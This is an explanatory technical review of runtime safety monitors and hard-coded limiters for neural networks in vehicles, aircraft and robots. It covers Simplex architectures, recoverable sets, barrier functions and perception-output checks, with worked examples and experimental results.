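# Hard-coded safety monitors for neural networks, and what they cost in expressiveness

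## What a safety monitor does, and how a neural network differs from what it was made for

A safety monitor watches another component while a system runs. When the system comes close to danger, the monitor raises an alarm, alters the output or hands control to something simpler. Engineers fit monitors where they cannot prove beforehand that the main component will always behave well, as in aircraft, trains, reactors and chemical plants, and more recently in vehicles and robots that rely on neural networks. The simplest monitor is a hard-coded limiter, a rule on inputs or outputs that engineers write at design time and that stays the same whatever data the system meets. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how far such a rule can protect people from a neural network's errors and how much useful behaviour it takes away.

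### How a monitor works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. A primary controller, which may be a human pilot, a complicated program or a neural network, proposes a command u. Nobody has verified this controller to the standard that safety requires. The monitor takes u and the current state of the system, and returns the command u′ that reaches the machine. It is designed first to keep the state within the safety constraints, and second to keep u′ as close to u as the first aim allows.

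A simple safety monitor is a delivery van's speed limiter, which compares the van's speed with a fixed cap of 50 km/h and cuts the throttle when the speed reaches it. A limiter can also act directly on a command, which engineers call clamping. If the command u must stay between −1 and 1, the limiter returns u′ = max(−1, min(1, u)), which leaves permitted commands unchanged and moves any other command to the nearest permitted value.

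*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists what monitors can observe besides speed, including a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, and the state of its surroundings. A traditional monitor compares these with safety properties that experts have derived from a hazard analysis and written formally. A specification is an explicit statement of which outputs are correct or safe for which inputs. The specification for the van's speed cap is one line long.

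On a steep descent, cutting the throttle may not keep the van at 50. A fallback then takes over, which can be a simpler trusted controller or a safe action. Here it is a routine that brakes the van to a halt. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which switches from a high-performance controller to a verified baseline when there is danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces its extension to self-driving vehicles. Designers also have to decide when the fallback gives back control. Some monitors return it as soon as the danger passes, while others first require a separate condition, such as an operator's approval.

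The cap makes sense on city streets but would create a hazard on a motorway. A monitor can also check whether a system is within its operating domain, which is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as weather, position or speed. Dario and colleagues built such a check for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Among other things, their operating domain required a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track and a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. A monitor can check both against readings from position and attitude sensors. The domain also required clear daylight with no fog or rain, but the monitor did not check this because the dataset had no record of weather or lighting.

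A monitor's performance can be measured by its coverage and its rate of false alarms. Coverage is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor detects and averts. If speeding causes 30 of every 100 dangerous situations the van gets into, and the cap averts all 30, its coverage is 30%, and making the cap more reliable can't raise that figure. A false alarm is an intervention when there is no danger. For example, when the van's wheels spin on ice, the wheel sensor may read 55 km/h while the van barely moves, and the cap cuts the throttle unnecessarily.

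People tolerate more false alarms when interruptions are less disruptive. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where a needless stop is a small nuisance but failing to detect a person is more serious, with an automatic system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives. One pilot in a study of that system thought a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and they would then lose its protection.

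### From range checks to monitored networks

The early devices were simple. A range check rejects implausible sensor readings, and an interlock keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift moves. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), count emergency shutdown systems in nuclear plants and automatic train protection among the classic safety-critical systems. Different fields reinvented the same arrangement under different names. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found it called the safety kernel, the safety manager, the safety bag and the emergency layer in the literature. They treat simplicity as its key characteristic, because a simple device is easier to make reliable.

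The early cases of safety monitors constraining neural networks came from aviation. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on an NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, in 2006 the network learned in real time during flight and changed the aircraft's handling while engineers injected failures through the flight controls. According to NASA slides by John Bosworth, the network ran on a separate processor with software of a lower assurance class, the control laws ran in a quadruple-redundant system, and a "floating limiter" restricted the network's signals.

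The X-62A has a similar arrangement. It is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA have let machine-learning models fly. The trade publication The Air Current reported that its "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, and that they stayed unchanged when a 2022 upgrade made room for the models. This type of monitor works the same way with a human pilot. The dive-recovery system, Auto GCAS, entered service on F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and whose aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds.

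All of these limits applied to quantities with known physical ranges. Deep learning then brought networks into a different part of the machine, its perception. In 2012 AlexNet, a network with many layers, recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier methods, and engineers began to use its successors to interpret camera images for cars, drones and surgical robots. Traditional monitors check a system's decisions, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that they are often designed on the assumption that its perception is correct. So during the 2010s researchers began to design monitors for the perception network.

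### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels goes in as a list of 921,600 numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant and, in a very common design, replaces negative results with zero. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁) from the image x, the second computes h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on. The last layer gives the output, such as a box around each pedestrian with a confidence score.

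A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the values in W and b. According to the National Academies, it adjusts millions or billions of them to reduce a "loss function", which measures the network's errors on examples whose right answers people have supplied. This makes the network a learned component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with ordinary software because data, rather than instructions, determine its behaviour. Engineers accept this because hand-written procedures do badly at tasks such as finding objects in images. Dario and colleagues argue that, in most cases, people use machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the operating domain well.

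The numbers h₁, h₂ and so on make up the learned representation, which encodes what the network has extracted from its input. Early layers hold raw detail, and later ones hold something closer to an interpretation of the scene. A monitor can read these numbers as easily as it reads a speed, but their meaning is unclear. The National Academies note that networks clearly extract informative features, but that it is hard to determine how those features are defined, so an engineer cannot inspect a network to find what it has failed to learn. A monitor could enforce a rule such as "unit 317 must stay below 4.2" as easily as the van's speed cap, but no hazard analysis would produce that limit.

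Researchers have tried setting a fixed threshold on the confidence score, which seems better suited to one. But networks can be wrong with high confidence, and Ferreira and colleagues warn against using raw scores to detect failures.

Neural networks also err far more often than the components safety engineers are used to. The National Academies call a 5% error rate excellent on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and contrast it with standards that require failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the error rate is per image, while such failure rates are usually per hour of operation, and misreading a single image often does no harm. The National Academies still judge the gap too wide to close with more training data alone.

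### Two requirements that look alike

Suppose the van's designers write down two requirements, "never exceed 50 km/h" and "never miss a pedestrian". A monitor can check the speed requirement by testing whether v ≤ 50, where v is the speed measured by a sensor. The pedestrian requirement can also be written as a rule: whenever the image contains a pedestrian, the output must contain a box around that pedestrian. But to check this rule, the monitor must first determine whether the image contains a pedestrian, which is the task the designers trained a network to do.

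Other sensors are enough for a monitor in some settings. For a factory robot that must not hit anyone, Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. On a road, however, an emergency braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian and slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. They argue that a car that stopped for every object would be too conservative, and that a rule on raw pixel values would be infeasible. They conclude that a monitor has to observe the network that detects pedestrians.

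### Three costs under one name

People often speak of a trade-off between safety limits and "expressiveness". The phrase runs together three costs that have different causes.

Expressiveness in the strict sense is the range of input-output functions that a network can represent with its limits in place. A driving network whose final layer cannot output more than 50 km/h will never give the right speed for a motorway, however long it is trained. One way to measure this harm is what Delseny and colleagues call approximation error, the distance between the desired function and the closest function that the chosen kind of model can represent. A limit can raise that error by removing functions from the range. If it removes only functions whose outputs would have been wrong anyway, the network becomes less expressive but the error stays the same.

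A filter is conservative when it forbids safe actions because it cannot distinguish them from unsafe ones. A filter that assumes a wet road every day will forbid 45 km/h near a crossing on a dry day, when the van could have stopped in time. The cause lies in the filter's model of the world and the mathematics behind it. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the safe regions engineers can compute for complex systems may be far smaller than the largest safe region that exists. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Simplex designs, where the main controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can draw the certified region around the backup. A better model or a tighter calculation reduces conservatism without changing the network.

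Availability cost is the share of all cases in which the network is right and the monitor rejects it. If a network reads 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the monitor rejects 30 of those, the availability cost is 3%. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced this measure and its counterpart, residual hazard, which is the share of all cases in which the network is wrong and the monitor fails to reject it. If the monitor in the same example catches 35 of the 50 wrong readings, 15 remain, and the residual hazard is 1.5%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the residual hazard and raises the availability cost. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) says a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available.

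### Four positions

The National Academies found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers interact very little, and views on limiters partly follow that division. Control engineers, especially in aviation, mostly want fixed limits outside the network, where they can verify the limits without understanding what is inside. Hobbs and colleagues argue for this approach. Dependable-computing researchers who work with vision networks, including Ferreira's and Dario's teams, accept that fixed limits cannot be applied to what such a network has learned, although Ferreira's team still considers traditional monitors indispensable for the other sensors. Many of these researchers, along with machine-learning researchers who study how to detect unusual inputs, favour a representation monitor, which compares the network's inner layers with patterns recorded or learned from data. Specialists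 in network design and formal verification would rather build the limit into the network, for example as an output constraint layer, a final layer that guarantees every output lies in a permitted set.

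## The case for fixed limits outside the network

Supporters of fixed limits outside the network argue that nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does, so people should rely on a component small enough to verify.

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that people need a near-complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for neural networks, so they propose surrounding the network with simpler guards and reducing how much the system relies on it. They point to the nuclear industry, which has long protected plants with several layers of this kind. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) calls the aim "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". In their view,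 attempts to make the network itself trustworthy typically give little credible assurance.

Some guards need no learned component. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is a geofence, a boundary that a vehicle must not cross, which a guard can enforce if it has the vehicle's position. Guarding a self-driving car is harder because the guard has to locate the other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard may need machine learning, but they ask that it differ from the network it checks.

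### Why testing is not enough

Suppose a network may cause a catastrophic failure no more than once in 10⁹ hours, a typical requirement in aviation. If the true rate were exactly at this limit, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours of testing would be e^(−T/10⁹). To bring that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need 340 years. Retraining the network would restart the count, because new weights define a different function.

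A guard makes it easier to show that dangerous commands rarely reach the machine. Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the guard lets through one dangerous command in a million. Dangerous commands then reach the machine once in 10⁹ hours. Testers can check the network's figure by running a single machine for about four months, and engineers can support the guard's figure with proof and inspection because the guard is small.

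The weak point in this sum is the one-in-a-million figure, which has to hold for the commands that the network gets wrong. If fog blinds both the network's camera and the guard's sensor, the guard will fail most often when the network is also failing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, recommend safety monitors for autonomous vehicles as a way to reduce the trust placed in learned components. But they warn engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and advise them to estimate the correlation from experiments where they can. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly notes that duplicating components gives little protection against design faults that the copies share. A backup that uses a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor is less likely to fail at the same time as the original.

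Safety engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a written argument that connects a claim such as "this vehicle is adequately safe" to evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for systems with learned components, on behalf of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their template for a monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and includes the recovery actions that follow an alarm. It also lists "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument. For example, an engineer who claims that a delivery van is safe because of its speed cap would have to answer the defeater that the hazard analysis missed a danger unrelated to speed.

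### The simplex architecture

The main working design of this type is the simplex architecture, which switches from a high-performance controller to a verified fallback. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1994 proposal by Sha and colleagues for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among the early uses. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 now describes a similar arrangement.

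Here the high-performance controller is a neural network, and a decision module does the switching. In each control cycle, which may last a few thousandths of a second, the following happens:

1. Sensors measure the state s of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The network proposes an action a.
3. The decision module works out whether a could bring the machine, by the next cycle, to a state from which the fallback can no longer guarantee safety.
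4. If it could not, the module sends a to the motors. Otherwise it discards a and sends the fallback's action instead.

The fallback can have a simpler job than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. A network may have to steer a van through traffic to an address, while the fallback may only have to stop the van, and engineers can verify a stopping routine much more easily than a driving one. The switching rule depends only on the machine and the fallback, so nobody has to prove it again when the network gets new weights.

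In the original design, once the fallback takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds two ways to hand control back. The decision module can simulate the network for a number of steps and return control if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the state is a set distance from the switching boundary. Both conditions are stricter than the absence of danger, because otherwise control could pass back and forth many times a second.

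### The recoverable set

The decision module has to hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still save the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint now. A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over from it and keep the machine in admissible states from then on. A van doing 20 m/s five metres from a wall is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no brakes can stop the van in time.

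Phan and colleagues give an exact definition. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine takes action a in state s, let β(s) be the action that the fallback chooses in s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is the largest set for which

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅.

One step under the fallback from any state in R leads to another state in R. The machine therefore never leaves R while the fallback is in control, and since R contains no unsafe state, the machine stays safe. For a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration a, R can be derived by hand and contains every state in which the braking distance v²/(2a) is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

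A monitor that checks only whether the present state lies in R can intervene too late. Suppose a van is travelling at 20 m/s, 34 m from a wall, with brakes that can slow it at 6 m/s². Its braking distance is 33.3 m, so the state is recoverable and the monitor lets the network act for one more cycle. If the cycle lasts 0.1 s and the network accelerates at 3 m/s², the van covers 2 m and reaches 20.3 m/s. It now needs 34.3 m to stop but has only 32 m. At the next check the monitor will detect that the state is no longer recoverable, but by then the fallback can't prevent the crash.

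Phan and colleagues list three ways to look one step ahead. Engineers can shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one cycle, and switch whenever the machine leaves the smaller set. This takes little computation but excludes some usable states. They can also simulate the proposed action for one cycle, which works if the model is deterministic. Or they can compute every state the machine might reach, given uncertainty about its motion, and check that all of them lie in R. Nesti and colleagues caution that this last calculation can need more memory and processing power than a real-time system has, and that it scales badly with the number of state variables.

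Finding R is usually the hard part. The rover's formula is a special case, and for most machines engineers can compute only part of R. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common method, in which the fallback's command is a fixed matrix multiplied by the state x. Engineers then look for a matrix P such that every state with xᵀPx < 1 is recoverable. These states form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as the state has variables. Checking the condition at runtime takes a few multiplications. But some recoverable states lie outside the ellipsoid, and the monitor takes control from the network there unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by preparing several fallbacks in advance. At runtime, their system constructs the safe region for the current context and switches between fallbacks to recover, which gives the network more freedom to act.

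### Barrier functions and shields

A simplex monitor replaces the network's whole command. Other filters adjust the command only as far as safety requires, for which they need to know which actions are permissible in each state. Control barrier functions provide this for machines that move continuously. Engineers choose a function h of the state x that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter permits a command u only if

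ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under u, and α is a positive constant. While h is large, the command may reduce it quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as well, so h never becomes negative. If the network proposes a forbidden command, the filter sends the nearest permitted one.

For the van, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2a). The condition then requires a deceleration of at least a(1 − αh/v). Suppose the van is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m away, with a = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second. Then h is 16.7 m and the filter requires braking of at least 3.5 m/s². It raises a network output of 2 m/s² to 3.5 m/s² but leaves an output of 5 m/s² unchanged. A simplex monitor would not intervene until h was almost zero, and would then brake at the full 6 m/s². Filtering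 is gentler, but filters that solve an optimisation problem in every cycle can introduce chattering, as Jäger and colleagues note.

Shields apply the same idea to systems with a finite number of states and actions, such as a robot on a grid of warehouse cells. Before deployment, an algorithm marks every collision state as bad. It then also marks as bad any state where every available action could lead to a bad state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Each remaining state has at least one action that avoids all the bad states. The shield is a table of these safe actions, and when the network picks an action that the table doesn't list for the current state, the shield substitutes one that it does. The table contains exactly the actions that are safe according to the model, but its size grows exponentially with the number of variables, and ten variables with 100 values each give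 10²⁰ states.

### A worked example: stopping distance

A limiter for a real car also has to allow for the time before the brakes take hold. If that reaction time is τ, the car needs a gap of

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the car covers 10 m before it starts to slow and 33.3 m while it brakes, for a total of 43.3 m. A gap of 50 m is therefore safe, with almost 7 m to spare.

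The engineers who set the limiter don't know what the road will be like, so they may assume weaker braking than the car can achieve. If they assume 4 m/s², the rule requires 10 + 50 = 60 m and rules out a gap of 50 m, even though that gap is safe. The limiter would slow the car to about 18 m/s at that distance, although the car could safely travel at almost 22 m/s with its real brakes. This loss, called conservatism, comes from a single number in the limiter's model of the car. Estimating the road's grip and updating the estimate as the car drives would recover much of the lost speed.

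An error in the other direction is more serious. On ice, the same car might manage only 2 m/s² and need 110 m to stop. A limiter set for 4 m/s² would still allow a gap of 60 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Engineers therefore choose pessimistic values, which make the limiter stricter than necessary on every dry day.

### What the guarantee assumes

The ice example breaks the assumption that the limiter's model of the dynamics is correct, or at least errs on the safe side. Every proof that a state is recoverable relies on the model's equations, so the proof no longer applies to the van if a heavy load lengthens its braking distance beyond what the equations predict.

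The stopping rule also needs a trustworthy measurement of d, which on a road often comes from a learned perception system. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that any system that interacts with the world needs an accurate model of it to calculate what to do, and that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception. If the network misses a pedestrian, d becomes the distance to whatever stands behind that person, and even a perfectly verified limiter will let the car continue at 20 m/s. The TIGARS notes suggest that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, although engineers may be able to formulate such properties for other learned components, such as planners.

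This is the most damaging objection to fixed limits outside the network, and their supporters respond by moving the safety monitor closer to the sensors. Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture to perception itself, and its successor, *Synergistic Simplex*, also lets the learned and safety components work together.

The fallback must also be safe in the situation where it takes over. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but it can be dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight. Even a safe stop may prevent the vehicle from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that existing filters focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. They don't check whether the vehicle can still pass its checkpoints within its remaining budget, so a delivery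 van could satisfy its safety monitor without making any deliveries.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module execute correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states. A neural network usually runs on a large operating system with unpredictable delays, and if the monitor shares that software, a crash or an attack could stop the monitor too. One remedy, which *S3A* describes, is to put the fallback and the decision module on a separate chip.

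### Tests with neural networks

Nesti and colleagues divided a single chip into two isolated virtual machines. The network ran in one, under Linux. The other handled the sensors, the motors, the fallback and the monitor, so the network could only propose commands.

They first tried this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the pole upright. The network was small, with 769 parameters, and had learned the task in simulation. The monitor computed xᵀPx from the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole, which took less than half a millionth of a second. When the value reached 1, the monitor switched to a standard linear controller, and it returned control to the network once the value fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the linear controller,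 which restored the balance.

They left out the one-step look-ahead, although they state that the guarantee requires it. The processor had little time to spare, their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and no failure occurred in their experiments. To check the ellipsoid, they sampled its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no unrecoverable states, but acknowledge that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. The pendulum on their bench therefore had weaker protection than the theory describes, even though the system has only four state variables.

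The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 m long, where a network turned distance readings into speed and steering commands. The safe side used only a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and not the camera. Nesti and colleagues defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. They set these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

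When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. To imitate an attack, the researchers then doubled the network's output, which raised the maximum speed it could command from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, apparently because the network had never driven that fast in training. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends and near the walls, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

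The side zones were less well justified than the front zone. The researchers checked the front zone at the rover's full speed of about 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the network's last layer could not output more than 1 m/s. Part of the safety argument therefore depended on a limit inside the untrusted network, which the simulated attack removed. The rover still got through, but a single run is little evidence of how often it would.

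Jäger and colleagues tested their design on a path-following robot. An earlier paper, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), had set out design considerations for combining controllers trained by reinforcement learning with a trusted fallback on such robots. Jäger and colleagues instead used a network trained to imitate examples of good control. They tested the design first on the equations of motion, then in a simulator that included effects the equations left out, and finally on a physical robot. The architecture kept the robot safe when they injected faults. The simulator stage addresses the assumption of a correct model most directly, because the monitor's equations don't fully describe the simulated robot.

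Phan and colleagues found that a network trained behind such a monitor can come to depend on it. They trained controllers for an inverted pendulum in two ways, both of which kept the pendulum safe during training. In one, the monitor replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unrecoverable action, and the fallback ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, they tested the controllers from 1,000 random starting states. The controllers trained with penalties proposed no unrecoverable actions, while those trained on replacements proposed them in every test run, probably because they were not trained on the results of their own bad actions.

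## The case that fixed limits cannot reach what a network has learned

A stopping rule is only as good as the distance it receives, and many dependable-computing researchers doubt that fixed limits can catch the mistakes of a perception network that supplies it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Engineers choose neural networks for tasks that nobody can fully specify.
2. A hard-coded limiter needs a rule about quantities that the system can measure.
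3. In perception, the quantity that matters, such as whether a shape is a person or a runway, is the one that the network supplies.
4. An independent check on that quantity therefore needs a second recogniser, which is usually another network.
5. Engineers could write rules about the values inside the network, but those rules would mean nothing to a safety engineer.

If all five are true, a fixed rule can restrict what a machine does with a network's output, but it can't detect that the output is wrong.

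Dario and colleagues make most of this argument. They accept that a traditional monitor can watch a network from outside using a second source of observations, but find this hard in computer vision, where there is no straightforward alternative to deep networks. They add that rules about neuron values or layer activations are opaque and give a safety engineer no useful information about the system.

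Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues already made two of these points in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). They wrote that people apply machine learning to safety-critical tasks when they can't program the function they need. They also noted that neurons don't have clear meanings as program variables do, which is one reason methods for testing software transfer badly to networks.

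The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from "nobody can write a full specification" to "nobody can write a useful rule".

### Specifying a pedestrian

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify a component completely and check each stage of the design against that specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that a component breaks this assumption when a training set replaces its specification. They credit Spanfelner and colleagues with the deeper objection that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A vehicle has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", and there is evidence that rules capture these categories only partly and that examples are needed too. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes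 the same conflict with the standard and adds that tests of perception are therefore incomplete in general.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists what the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves unspecified. Engineers would have to state which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many wrong classifications in a row can occur before the vehicle does something unsafe.

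Training examples can't replace a specification. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, consider images of 512 by 512 pixels with 2²⁴ possible colours per pixel. There are 2^6,291,456 such images, so any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a specification is valuable because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set does not. They also weighted the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, and estimated that about half do not apply to a component without a specification.

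Salay and Czarnecki did not conclude that engineers should give up on rules. They asked for the strongest partial specification that engineers can write. In their notation, a specification is a pair of conditions, pre and post, on a function F, such that for every input I,

if I satisfies pre, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post.

A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification can permit several but still rules some out, and a monitor can check at runtime whether the network's output is one the specification permits.

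Salay and Czarnecki give two partial rules for pedestrians. The first is a necessary condition that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. The second is a sufficient condition that anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is a pedestrian. A monitor can use the height rule to reject a "pedestrian" three metres tall, but not to find a pedestrian the network has missed. For that it needs a sufficient condition, and to apply this one it would have to find legs and heads in an array of pixels. Nobody can fully specify a leg either, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition would also miss a person in a wheelchair.

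Necessary conditions are easier to check than sufficient ones, but they catch only false detections, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. They do not catch missed detections, and missing a pedestrian can lead to a death.

Even the height rule needs the object's distance, which the network does not output. A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows an object of height H at distance d as a box about fH/d pixels high. If f is 1,000 pixels and the box is 200 pixels high, the object is 2 m tall at a distance of 10 m and 4 m tall at 20 m. The monitor must therefore get the distance from another sensor or from an assumption about where the object touches the ground.

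One way around the grounding problem is to have a model recognise the parts. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) describes a monitor that checks whether each detected person is consistent with finer-grained information about body parts. Salay and Czarnecki suggest deformable part models, which represent a body as a set of connected parts. Engineers can interpret these models and a program can match them to an image, but they still learn partly from examples. Both methods make the rule checkable by adding a second learned recogniser, as the argument implies.

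### What checks on the output catch

Some errors are visible in the output itself, or in a comparison of outputs over time. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) gives examples from driving footage. One check flagged a network that drew three boxes for a single truck. Another compared a camera network's boxes with those of a lidar model, and flagged a scene in which the camera network had missed a car on the right and the lidar model had drawn too large a box for a truck on the left. Such a comparison can show that something is wrong, but when both models make mistakes, it can't establish which one the vehicle should rely on.

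Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, built a fuller set of checks that needs only the camera. They divided each image in part of KITTI, a public collection of driving footage, into 54 regions and recorded the smallest and largest labelled box for each class of object in each region. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if a detected box is outside the recorded size range or if its class never appeared in that region. In one case, the detector labelled a traffic light as a van, and the monitor rejected the detection because no van that small had appeared there.

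Two further checks compare successive frames. One flags an object that disappears anywhere other than where labelled objects normally leave the picture. The other tracks objects without using their classes and raises an alarm if an object's class changes between frames, for example from truck to tram.

The researchers first altered correct labels at random to see how many errors the monitor would catch. They then ran it on a real detector's output in five scenarios and checked every alarm by hand. The totals for the real detector are sums across the five scenarios.

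| Check | Errors inserted | Caught | False alarms | Real detector: correct alarms | Real detector: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 34 | 27 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Size | 50 | 47 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| Lost object | 112 | 109 | 10 | 486 | 79 |
| Changed class | 180 | 180 | 2 | 153 | 14 |

About 87% of the alarms on the real detector were correct. Because the researchers examined only the alarms, these results don't show how many of the detector's errors the monitor missed. The errors they inserted were also random, and a real network's mistakes may be more plausible.

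Most of the alarms concerned lost objects. *Albireo* (2026), a system for efficient video detection, attributes the frequency of such losses to scoring each frame separately. A detector that does this may find an object in one frame and miss it in the next because of motion blur, a change in light or a partial obstruction, an effect known as flicker. *Albireo* briefly keeps a confirmed object in its output at the position predicted from its earlier motion, with increasing uncertainty. A safety monitor could use the same rule to keep a pedestrian from disappearing from the output for a tenth of a second. But the rule needs an earlier detection, so it can't help with a pedestrian the network never detects.

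The location check performed worst on the inserted errors, missing 7 of 34. Each region is 138 pixels wide and about 62 high, so a box can shift by more than 100 pixels and stay in the same region. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the van's lane and the network puts the box a metre to one side, on the pavement. The box's size, class and location are all plausible, and it moves smoothly from frame to frame, so it would pass all four checks and the van might not brake.

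Engineers can allow for small errors in a detector's bounding boxes. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) did this by adding a conservative processing step after a pedestrian detector. They then translated their safety argument into formal proof obligations, and theorem proving revealed claims that the argument had left out. A fixed step like this can make up for an error only within the margin its designers allowed, and it cannot help when the network produces no box.

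Chen and colleagues' checks also combine features of a hard-coded limiter and a learned monitor. Engineers chose the form of the rules, but the numbers came from labelled data, so a rare but real event can trigger an alarm. The researchers attribute the location check's false alarms partly to the limited variety of scenes they used to build it. Still, an engineer can read every entry in the table of sizes and understand what it permits, which is impossible with a table of neuron values.

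### When a simpler measurement is enough

A second recogniser is unnecessary when a simpler requirement than the network's is enough for safety. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, engineers can't fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and meet it with lidar or radar and ordinary signal processing. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a car that avoids all obstacles avoids all pedestrians. The simpler requirement is not enough if the car can't avoid a collision and has to choose what to hit.

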